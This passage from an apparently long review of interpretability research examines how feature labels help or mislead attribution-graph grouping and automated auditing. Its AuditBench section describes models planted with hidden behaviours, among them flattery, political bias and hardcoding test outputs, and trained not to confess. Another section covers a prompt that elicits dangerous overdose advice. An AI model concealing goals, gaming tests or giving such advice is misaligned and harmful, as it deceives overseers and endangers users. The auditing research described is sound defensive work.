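The pipeline instructs GPT-5 mini to leave features for prepositions, articles and punctuation ungrouped, and its last phase breaks up any grammatical groups that remain. This is sensible if the labels are right, but it can remove an output feature whose label describes only the words it fires on.

In an invented graph for the Dallas prompt, one feature fires on "is" and promotes the names of capital cities. It gets 0.6 of its input from a Texas group and 0.4 from a "capital" group, and it supplies 0.5 of the input to the answer "Austin". The Texas and "capital" groups also each supply 0.1 of the input to "Austin" directly.

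If the feature's label is "say a capital city", the named groups account for 0.7 of the answer's direct input. The total influence of Texas is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Now suppose that the label is "prepositions and linking verbs", a fair description of the activating tokens. GPT-5 mini leaves the feature ungrouped, and the later phases don't group it either because they rely on the same label. The named groups then account for only 0.2 of the answer's direct input, and the visible influence of Texas falls to 0.1. A reader of the simplified graph would think that Texas hardly matters, although the underlying edges haven't changed.

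GPT-5 mini tends to avoid "say" labels in unclear cases, which makes this error more likely. A borderline output feature will tend to get a label about the tokens that activate it. If those tokens are grammatical, as they often are, the feature will be discarded under the grouping instructions. The relevant feature in the real Dallas graph avoided this because it was labelled "say capital city". Patel and colleagues don't report how many output features their labels miss.

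The rule is also a problem when the investigator is studying grammar. Four of the 15 hand-annotated graphs are for sentences like "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are" because the subject is plural. The general instructions allow an exception for prompts about grammar, but those for the first phase forbid grammatical groups "under any circumstances". The published scores are averages over all 15 graphs, so they don't show how well the pipeline handled these four.

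A method that relies only on labels will also miss whatever the labels describe badly. When Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on the model's neurons instead of transcoder features, it grouped 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the features. On a prompt about Burlington, the neuron graph had no group for Vermont, while the transcoder graph did.

### Coherent groups that miss the mechanism

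Patel and colleagues also tried the pipeline on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had found that language models add along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. The automatic groups had names such as "plus sign", "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'". A language model sorted all 1,885 group names by type. Of these, 65% referred to tokens in the problem, 29% referred to producing a number, and only 12 names (under 1%) described a step in the arithmetic.

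Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The researchers conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group may reveal nothing about the computation. This probably happens because the labels are based on ordinary text, where digits appear mostly in dates, prices and quantities, so a feature that helps with addition gets a label about years. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting each feature's activity on 10,000 sums.

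The pipeline is cheap enough for open-ended searches, and Patel and colleagues tried one on 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages. At 5 cents a graph, the annotation would cost about $50. GPT-5.4 then used the group names and a sample of the labels to rate each graph on criteria such as whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. The researchers used the ratings to pick ten graphs, reviewed them by hand, and found two interesting.

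In one of the two graphs, the model completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph has several groups about rivers, although the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that the river features reflect planning. But the features may instead have been responding to what the model had already read, since highways often follow rivers. Steering the river features might help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report trying it. The other graph, in which the model is about to name an Academy Award category, has separate groups for animation, documentaries and other films.

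A search for surprising graphs also tends to select graphs with wrong labels. The label "Capital (economics)" in a graph about state capitals looks just like a hidden concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Reviewers can catch this mistake by reading the activating passages for ten graphs, but they can't recover an interesting graph that GPT-5.4 rated poorly because its important features had dull labels.

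### Grouping by causes and effects

ADAG, from the team behind the neuron graphs in the previous section, removes labels from the grouping step. Arora and colleagues applied it to the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the method would also work on features. For each neuron f on a given prompt, it computes two lists of numbers, one for inputs and one for outputs:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i(f) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

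$$\mathrm{Contrib}_j(f) = f \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial f}$$

Here x_i is the list of numbers representing the i-th token of the prompt, and y_j is the model's score for a possible next token j. The input attribution estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from each prompt token. The output contribution estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. Both use gradients from a simplified model with fixed attention patterns.

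A neuron that fires on "is" in the Dallas prompt might have high input attributions for "Dallas" and "capital" and a high output contribution for "Austin". These values are a much better guide to its role than a label about the word "is".

Arora and colleagues tested how often such a role depends on distant text. For 128 random neurons from each layer, they took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly and measured how much of the input attribution fell on the eight preceding tokens. This nearby text explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions later in the text. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position. The tokens a unit promotes immediately can therefore be a poor guide to its effect.

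The measurement covers neurons, and transcoder features may behave differently. An explainer also usually gets more than eight tokens of context, but it has to infer which earlier words mattered.

To decide whether two neurons belong together, ADAG computes the similarity a of their input attributions and the similarity c of their output contributions, both as cosine similarities with negative values set to zero. It combines them as a harmonic mean and averages the result over the prompts where both neurons appear:

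$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

For a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, s is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions score zero, which discourages grouping them. A standard clustering algorithm then forms the groups, and the researchers choose how many. With 16 groups, 0.1% of pairs in the same group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a simpler method.

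ADAG uses language models only after the nodes are grouped. One model writes several candidate descriptions of a group's input attributions, and another does the same for its output contributions. From each set, ADAG keeps the description that best helps a scorer predict the real values, as measured by correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a name of one to three words.

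An expert and the language models each described eight hand-made groups from the Dallas graph, using the same evidence. The expert's mean correlation was 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, and the models' was 0.77 and 0.81. Part of the models' lead may come from selection, because they wrote 20 descriptions of each group and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. The automatic scorer may also have undervalued the expert's descriptions, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison. On one group, "say Austin", the expert's description of the inputs scored 0.67 and the models' scored 0.44.

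On addition, ADAG's names come closer to describing arithmetic than Patel and colleagues' names do, because its evidence comes from the sums themselves. In the graph for 18 + 24, ADAG named one group "sums near 42", but across all 10,000 problems, the group also responds to sums near 140. Removing or doubling any single group in that graph never changed the model's top answer.

### Groups whose effect contradicts their name

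Interventions on the Dallas prompt gave good support for the most important names. Removing the group "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead of a capital.

In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the group name "Sacramento S-capitals" was misleading. Removing the group on the Dallas prompt reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. Arora and colleagues describe it in their text as a broad group for capitals, but an investigator who had only the name would probably skip it when studying Texas. Names can also change between runs, presumably because a language model writes them. Two of the paper's tables seem to list the same Llama group under different names, "not[southern capitals]" and "not[major capitals]".

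A harder test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user is in a hurry, complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, and asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama recommended taking all five at once in one response. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of this prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and then removed or doubled each group while the model answered the original prompt 50 times. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful according to Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after intervening on each of six groups.

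| Name of group | Removed | Doubled | Does the effect fit the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88 | 20 | Yes |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12 | 90 | The name doesn't predict an effect |
| urgent medication reminders | 0 | 52 | The name doesn't predict an effect |
| medication safety deflection | 0 | 38 | No, removing it prevents harmful answers |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56 | 38 | No, removing it increases harmful answers |
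| safety refusal trigger | 28 | 66 | No, doubling it increases harmful answers |

With 50 answers per condition, chance could easily explain a change from 28% to 38%, but not the larger changes. If the true rate were still 28%, the probability of getting no harmful answers in 50 would be less than one in a million.

An engineer who had only the names might remove "unsafe pill advice framing" to make the model safer, which would double the rate of harmful answers. Few people would connect the name of the group that most deserves attention, "ridiculous-to-introductory", with safety. Arora and colleagues base their account of "urgent medication reminders" more on the intervention than on the name. They suggest that this group is responsible for following instructions in general, and in their text they call it "medical pronouns".

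The mismatches may arise partly because the output contributions cover only the first token of the answer, while the intervention changes the neurons at every token. A group could promote a cautious opening and still be necessary for the specific advice that follows. Doubling a group can also push the model outside its normal range. When "safety refusal trigger" was doubled, 24% of the answers were incoherent, compared with 5% before.

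### Naming features from test prompts

Birardi and Paulo replace the explainer with fixed rules. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, to build graphs for Gemma 2 2B. A language model reads the original prompt and writes four or five similar ones, called probe prompts. For Dallas these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The software records where each feature fires on these prompts and names it as follows:

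- A feature that fires most strongly on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes gets that word as its name, such as "Texas".
- A later-layer feature that fires mainly on grammatical words gets the name of the nearest content word within seven tokens, as in "Say (Austin)".
- A feature that is active across much of the text gets a name such as "(capital) related".
- Most other features take the name of the content word on which they fire most strongly.

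Features with the same name and the same type of role form a group. Because each assignment follows from a threshold, an investigator can trace why a feature was assigned to its group.

The method works well on one feature in layer 20. On the original Dallas prompt, this feature fires weakly on "is", so it looks like a feature for a common verb. On a probe prompt that ends "is the capital city", it fires about 17 times as strongly on "the", just before "capital". The software therefore labels it "Say (capital)". Patel and colleagues' pipeline would discard this type of feature if its label mentioned only the verb.

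The disadvantage is that names can come only from words in the prompts. "Texas" is available as a name because the language model that writes the probes recognises the question and includes the word. If a feature represented something nobody expected, such as a hidden aim, it would be named after whichever probe word happened to activate it. Some names are also crude, such as "Island" for a feature that seems to detect Rhode Island. The rules depend on a list of 87 English grammatical words, and gave incoherent results on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added a French list.

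### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo test their groups with swaps. To change Texas into California, they suppress the features in groups named after Texas, its capital and the city in the prompt, and amplify the corresponding groups from a California graph. The swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains California's capital. The software selects features by group name, so bad names should make swaps fail.

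The test covered four kinds of question, about state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. One control used random features from outside the named groups, with the same number in each layer. Another took the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the named ones. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps.

| Questions | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
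|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The comparison gives the named groups an advantage because they had more attempts. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups at a range of strengths and kept the best result. They also tried a range of strengths for the controls, but used only three sets of random features and one set of influential features. When they used all the groups at a single strength, the success rate for state capitals was 31.4%. An appendix gives the random features' average success rate for state capitals as 4.6%, which is inconsistent with the 0.7% given for the best of the three sets. Even with the less favourable figures, the named groups did much better than the random features.

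Birardi and Paulo ran a further experiment with the shuffled-label control that Patel and colleagues' study lacks. They used Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point. The swap succeeded for 40 states with the automatic Texas groups and for 38 with a set of human-made groups. When they shuffled the names of the human-made groups, the swap failed for all 49 states, although they again tried the same combinations and a range of strengths. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that a group's name carries information about what its features do. However, the experiment covers only one target state, and they didn't shuffle the automatic names.

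The human groups achieved nearly the same result with an average of 4 amplified features per attempt, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups. The automatic groups probably include many features that contribute little to the answer, and a shared name can make these look as relevant as the important ones.

Failed swaps can show what is wrong with a name. When the researchers tried to change Vermont into Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" features seem to represent cities in the state more than its capital. When they tried to change Windows into Oculus, the model should have named the founder of Oculus, but it produced "Rift", the company's headset. The group that was supposed to represent the company apparently represented its product.

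Suppressing an answer is a much weaker test than replacing it. In the swap experiments, single sets of random features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, and did so more often than the named groups in three of the four kinds of question. The swap interventions were stronger than those of Patel and colleagues, which only set features to zero or doubled them, but a fall in the probability of "Austin" is still poor evidence that a group represents Texas, because many unrelated disturbances could cause it. The rise after doubling is better evidence, and a successful swap to another state's capital is stronger again.

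## Giving labels to an automated auditing agent

The pipelines in the previous section use a language model to group and name the nodes of a graph. An investigator agent runs the whole audit, including deciding which labels to follow up. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each of twelve tools helps such an agent. One of the tools is a list of labelled features. The study covers many more hidden behaviours than the reward-model replication described earlier, which Sheshadri also led.

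### Fifty-six models that hide something

The benchmark consists of 56 modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

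Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two forms of training against confession. The researchers planted it by training the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, using conversations from which they had edited out the confessions. The harsher form of this training also penalised the original confessions.

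The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target and gets at most one extra tool per configuration. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses. The run succeeds if a second model judges that any guess captures the hidden behaviour. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per target.

This test is lenient because the agent knows that somebody planted a behaviour and can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. It succeeds if the right idea is anywhere on its list, whereas a real auditor would also have to identify which idea was right.

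### A feature list filtered by label

The SAE tool takes no input from the agent. It produces its list in four steps:

1. The software runs the target on 50 generic questions, such as "What are you not allowed to say?", and records the activations at layer 50.
2. It passes them through Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, keeps the 50 most active features at each token, and looks up their labels.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes features about punctuation, grammar, code syntax, generic assistant behaviour and similar matters.
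4. Haiku scores from 0 to 1 how far the remaining features at each token share a specific theme. The software discards every token that scores below 0.4.

Haiku judges the features from their labels in both filtering steps, so a wrong label can remove a feature before the agent sees it. In the first step, Haiku is instructed to be "very aggressive", to exclude a feature when in doubt, and to exclude any feature without a meaningful description.

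Two features from the reward-model audit show how the filters could discard useful features. Feature 30277 tracked the exploited biases, but its label would probably have described technical and scientific text, and the filters are instructed to reject technical terminology and technical writing. Feature 6725 might also be removed, even with an accurate label, because the first filter is meant to remove labels like "Generic AI Self-Description".

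The second filter favours themes that many features share, so it can tolerate some scattered labelling errors. In an invented example, 18 of the 20 features left at a token concern AI policy, and a third of those 18 have misleading labels. Twelve would still appear to concern AI policy, which would probably be enough to keep the token. But a single informative feature among 19 unrelated ones would be lost, however good its label.

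The researchers chose the 0.4 threshold by trying different values on 12 of the targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the hidden behaviour and judged, for each value, whether the remaining features were strong evidence of it. Sonnet also worked from the labels, so this procedure favours labels that look relevant, whether or not they describe their features correctly.

### Little benefit from the features

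With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It gives the target raw text fragments to continue, such as "INTERNAL MEMO:", without chat formatting. A helper model writes 20 or 100 fragments at a time, and the agent receives all the continuations.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0 |
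| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Writing the start of the target's answers, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9 |
| Answers steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target. The average effect of all five tools that read or alter activations depended on how the target was trained. On models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, the success rate averaged 46.9% with these tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the same milder training, both figures were about 34%. After the harsher training, the tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained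 ones.

In the LessWrong discussion of *AuditBench*, one reader found this result surprising because the models had been trained to withstand questioning, but not inspection of their activations. The reader called it "a meaningful negative update" on this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another agreed about the best current methods but thought much better ones might exist. The second view seems right to me, especially as the black-box tools also did poorly on the hardest targets. On conversation-trained models with the harsher training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

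These figures come from a second round of experiments. About 11% of the training pairs for the harsher method had mistakenly trained models to write the user's side of the conversation, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the tests. In the original results, which Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026, chat alone scored about 37%, and helper-model tools already scored highest.

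The SAE tool did help on one target, a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAE features. The SAE features included some for AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed.

By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap this large in the tool's favour about once in 130 comparisons, and it could have appeared on any of 56 targets. The relevant labels make luck a less likely explanation. But this target was one of the 12 used to set the filter's threshold, which may have made the tool look better than it would on a new model. Two of the helper-model tools each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same target.

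### Why useful evidence didn't help the agent

The researchers also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, Haiku received all of a tool's output in a single prompt and made ten guesses. In another, a judge was told the hidden behaviour and decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers propose three reasons why.

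One explanation is that agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without the helper, the agent never tried it. This explanation fits the SAE tool less well, because a single call returns the entire list.

Another explanation is that noisy output distracts the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. A list of SAE features poses a similar problem, since the agent must decide which labels matter without knowing what it is looking for. The agent's list also included features from 50 questions, while the tests without an agent used features from only one question, "What is your goal?"

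Finally, recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer from the evidence. When given an impossible coding problem, one target model writes code that returns the expected outputs for the test cases, then presents it as a complete solution. After the SAE tool found a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding but didn't test for hardcoded answers.

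That label is relevant to someone who already knows the behaviour, but it describes a topic, and the same feature might well activate in a model that solves programming problems honestly. To discover the behaviour from the label, the agent would have had to think of giving the model an impossible problem and checking how its code passed the tests. A more precise label might not have made that step easier.

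### How much of this is label error?

The study used only one set of labels, so it can't separate the effect of label errors from the tool's other weaknesses. Errors may have hidden useful features at the filtering stage or led the agent to follow false leads. The overall result and the case of the hardcoded tests don't show how often either happened.

Some of the problems would remain even with perfect labels. The 50 questions are about the model itself and include no programming tasks or policy debates, so features tied to those contexts may never fire. The tool also ranks features only by how active they are, so features that are equally active in the original Llama stay on the list and can distract the agent. Ranking features by the difference in activity between the two models would remove many of them.

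Agents also misread evidence that involved no features. One target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents took it for sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

One could measure how much label errors hurt agents' performance by giving agents the same features with three sets of labels: the existing ones, careful labels written by experts, and the existing ones shuffled among the features. If agents did as well with the shuffled labels as with the existing ones, the existing labels would not be helping them. If they did better with the expert labels, the difference would be an estimate of how much label errors reduce performance. The filters also depend on the labels, so one would have to rerun them for each set.

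### Finding features without labels

An agent can also search for features by experiment. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Instead of using labels, it writes up to 64 test passages per request, and the software returns the features' activations and ranks on them.

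The benchmark covers 20 concepts and compares the chosen feature with a reference feature that experts selected from Neuronpedia. Three scores count equally. The selectivity score measures how well the feature separates passages about the concept from similar and unrelated ones. The steering score measures how far adding the feature makes the model write about the concept. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is on relevant passages:

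$$\mathrm{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{exp}}{r_f + r_{exp}}$$

Here r_f is the average position of the chosen feature when all the features are ordered by activation, and r_exp is the average position of the reference feature. A score of 100 means the two features are equally prominent.

The best of ten agents, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had an overall score of 65.8, compared with 85.6 for the experts' features. Its selectivity score was close to theirs (92.9 against 98.9), but the highest steering score among the agents was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. The steering comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the software set the strength of the agents' features subject to a limit on incoherent output, while the reference features kept a fixed strength.

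Agents can run experiments to catch mistakes that a label could hide. When looking for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that activated at 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested phrases unrelated to cats, and the feature activated at 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter". The agent rejected the feature because it was detecting the letters "cat".

But agents also misread their own measurements, and removing labels doesn't prevent this. On the Portuguese task, Opus 5 submitted a feature that activated at 3.8 on the Portuguese passage and 4.5 on an English translation. On a task about clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 submitted a feature that activated at 70.3 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and dismissed that activation as negligible.

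The overall score can also undervalue a useful feature. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the test passages perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature (88.8 against 85.0). Sol's feature got a rank score of only 4.0 because its average position was about 49 times lower on the list.

Tan and colleagues didn't give any agent the labels for comparison, so their results don't show whether labels would have helped. Their agents also start with the concept, which the AuditBench agent has to discover. A method like theirs could replace a label search once an auditor has a suspicion, but the auditor would still need another way to form that suspicion.

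### Predicting what would change an answer

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether labels help explain a behaviour that has already appeared, which is a different task from finding a hidden one. They used behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstates the range of numbers that a piece of code can return, evidently because the names of the code's two inputs mislead it. It makes the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs are called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they are called "a" and "b".

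From cases like this, the researchers built 1,294 claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change how often Gemma shows a behaviour. The edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points for true claims and by at most 15 for false ones. A predictor agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. When given the SAE tool, it could also make up to five requests, each for the 15 most active features and their Neuronpedia labels at up to 32 tokens.

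The researchers tested two other tools in the same way. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation without being asked a question. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
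| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With labelled SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini significantly worse. With Opus, changing the number of requests or tokens made no clear difference. A second target model, Qwen3 8B, gave the same result.

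The features changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 13% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones, and about three quarters of those changes were to "no effect". Switching to "no effect" corrected its answers on false claims but introduced errors on true ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Opus may have failed to find a link between the edit and the behaviour in the features and wrongly concluded that there was none.

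Feature labels are poorly suited to showing what caused a mistake. The agent might learn from accurate labels that the model represents parameter names and numerical ranges, but not that the names caused the mistake. The free descriptions rarely gave the cause either. A judge found an explicit statement of it for only 3 of 479 true claims.

Like AuditBench, this study didn't vary label quality. But the two tools that don't use stored labels did no better, which suggests that correcting the labels alone wouldn't have been enough. The result applies only to reading features, because the predictor wasn't allowed to steer the model. Steering would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

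Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier successes to how a behaviour gets into the model. Narrow training often leaves a concept active when the prompt is unrelated to it, such as AI regulation in answers to generic questions. An auditor can notice this with only a rough label. Something in the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour, so the relevant concepts don't look out of place.

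### Activation oracles instead of stored labels

Unlike a stored label, which describes what a feature usually responds to in web text, an activation oracle describes what is present at one token in one conversation. It therefore avoids some of the errors described earlier, because its description doesn't depend on whether a feature fired often enough to get a label or whether 100 other features share that label. It may also identify that "capital" means a city in a particular sentence.

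AuditBench allows a rough comparison of the oracle and the SAE tool, because both worked from the same 50 questions and took no input from the agent. On the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle and 8 of 16 with SAE features. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the agent did better with the oracle than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. These results may reflect the effect of poor labels, but the oracle also read a different layer. The researchers had to filter the oracle's answers too, so filtering could remove useful evidence from either tool.

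Descriptions written on the spot can still be too vague. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the oracle's answers were sometimes too general or noisy to guide an investigation, much like a label that fits many kinds of text. Descriptions can also be plausible but misleading, as a natural-language autoencoder's were in one of the prediction tests. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions at those tokens reasonably mentioned famous streamers, since xQc is one. The predictor concluded that the default setting didn't matter and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the setting eliminated the behaviour. A feature labelled "names of streamers" could have caused the same mistake.

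Unlike a label, an oracle's answer also depends on the question and can vary between attempts, which is presumably why the AuditBench tool queries the oracle five times at every token. An oracle's description applies to a single activation, so checking it reveals little about the next one, whereas an investigator can check a feature's label against new passages and reuse the result whenever the same feature appears.

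## Testing a label before relying on it

An investigator can test a label in several ways, from reading more of the existing evidence to altering the feature while the model runs. The table lists the main tests roughly in order of cost. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built could run all of them for $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, as noted earlier. At that price, checking 40 features that an audit's conclusion depends on would cost $16 to $68, and checking every feature in a 16,384-feature SAE about $6,400 to $28,000.

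| Test | What it requires | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Read weaker activations as well as the strongest | Existing passages | A label that fits only the feature's peaks |
| Look at the promoted tokens | A calculation from the model's weights | A label that leaves out the effect on the output |
| Write passages that should activate the feature | New text | A label that is too broad or names the wrong concept |
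| Write passages that shouldn't activate it | New text that resembles the old | A label that is too narrow |
| Change one element at a time | Matched pairs of sentences | A label for something that merely accompanies the real trigger |
| Try to break the label | Unusual cases, usually over several rounds | A label with its boundaries in the wrong place |
| Steer or remove the feature | Repeated runs of the altered model | A claim that the feature affects the answer |

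### The "video" feature

One feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent examined turned out to respond to recorded evidence, though it had seemed to respond to the word "video". The test with music videos below comes from their work. The other results are invented to show how the other tests would apply to such a feature.

Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly all resemble "the video shows the suspect leaving". The label "video" fits them perfectly. But the feature also activates, more weakly, on a taped phone call and a photograph from a speed camera. Weak activations are noisy, so one odd passage is no reason to drop a label, but several with something in common suggest that another label may fit better.

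The promoted tokens might include "footage" and "shows", which would suit either label. For many features, this check is inconclusive. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate two scores for every token t in the model's vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{in}_t = e \cdot E_t \qquad \mathrm{out}_t = \mathrm{norm}(d) \cdot U_t$$

Here e and d are the feature's encoder and decoder directions. E_t is the list of numbers that represents token t when the model reads it, and U_t is the list the model uses to score t as the next token. A high first score means the token tends to switch the feature on, and a high second score means the feature promotes the token. Liu and Deng looked for features whose top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in how the model represents them, and whose scores were concentrated on a few tokens. By their criteria, about a quarter of the features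 in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent set of tokens. That share depends on thresholds they chose partly by inspection, but it suggests that a jumbled list of promoted tokens isn't evidence against a label.

The feature's depth also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers promote a coherent set of tokens, although many respond to one. An investigator would learn very little there from promoted tokens alone. Other features act by changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng identified these features from the weights and then removed them one at a time. Removing one typically changed attention at least nine times as much as removing a comparable feature. An investigator would not discover this role from the activating passages or the promoted tokens.

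The agent's decisive test used sentences about music videos, which should activate the feature if the correct label is "video" but not if it is "recorded evidence". The results favoured "recorded evidence". A sentence about gardening would have been useless here because the feature should stay inactive under either label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses this problem by choosing non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, which are more likely to expose an overly broad label. It also proposes a structured form of explanation, since a single phrase often fails to cover a feature that responds to several things.

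Matched pairs of sentences show which part of a sentence activates a feature. To test the label "recorded evidence", an investigator could start with "She showed the police a video of the crash". Replacing "video" with "drawing" removes the recording. Replacing "the police" with "her friends" keeps the recording but makes it less likely to be evidence. If only the first change stops the feature from activating, the label is too narrow.

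The investigator tests a label such as "recorded evidence of a crime" on borderline cases. A referee's replay is a recording that settles a dispute but has nothing to do with crime, while a signed witness statement is evidence but not a recording. If the feature activates on the replay but not on the statement, the investigator can keep the label but should broaden it to include recorded evidence outside the law.

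More testing doesn't always produce a better label. In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. Its runs used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, and it tended to favour recent findings over early ones. Final labels improved when the agent saved its observations during the run and retrieved them before writing. A human tester could likewise keep notes and reread them before writing the label, and could also decide before each test which result would count against it.

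### Separating rival labels

Choosing between labels is hardest when they all fit the evidence that prompted them. The remedy is to write sentences for which the labels make different predictions. The table shows what four candidate labels predict for the "video" feature.

| Sentence | "video" | "recorded evidence" | "recordings of any kind" | "criminal trials" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors played a video of the robbery | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
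| The band released a video for its new single | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Prosecutors played an audio tape of the phone call | Silent | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The band released an audio tape of the concert | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Prosecutors read out a letter from the victim | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |

If the strongest activating passages all resemble the first sentence, reading more of them won't help to choose between the labels. The other four sentences help because each label predicts a different pattern of results across them. Without the last sentence, "recorded evidence" and "criminal trials" would predict the same results, so the quality of the comparison depends on which rival labels are listed.

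One sentence of each kind isn't enough, because features sometimes fail to fire on text that fits their label. To compare "video" with "recorded evidence", an investigator could write ten pairs, each with one sentence like the second in the table and one like the third. If both kinds were equally likely to produce the stronger activation, the evidence sentence would do so in at least nine of the ten pairs only about 1% of the time. Very weak activations on both kinds would suggest that neither label describes the feature's main trigger, even if the difference between them were consistent.

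### "Reasoning" features that respond to stock phrases

Labels for abstract behaviour especially need this kind of test because such behaviour usually comes with stock phrases. A model reasoning step by step tends to write "wait" and "let me check", so a feature for those phrases would fire on the same passages as a feature for the reasoning itself.

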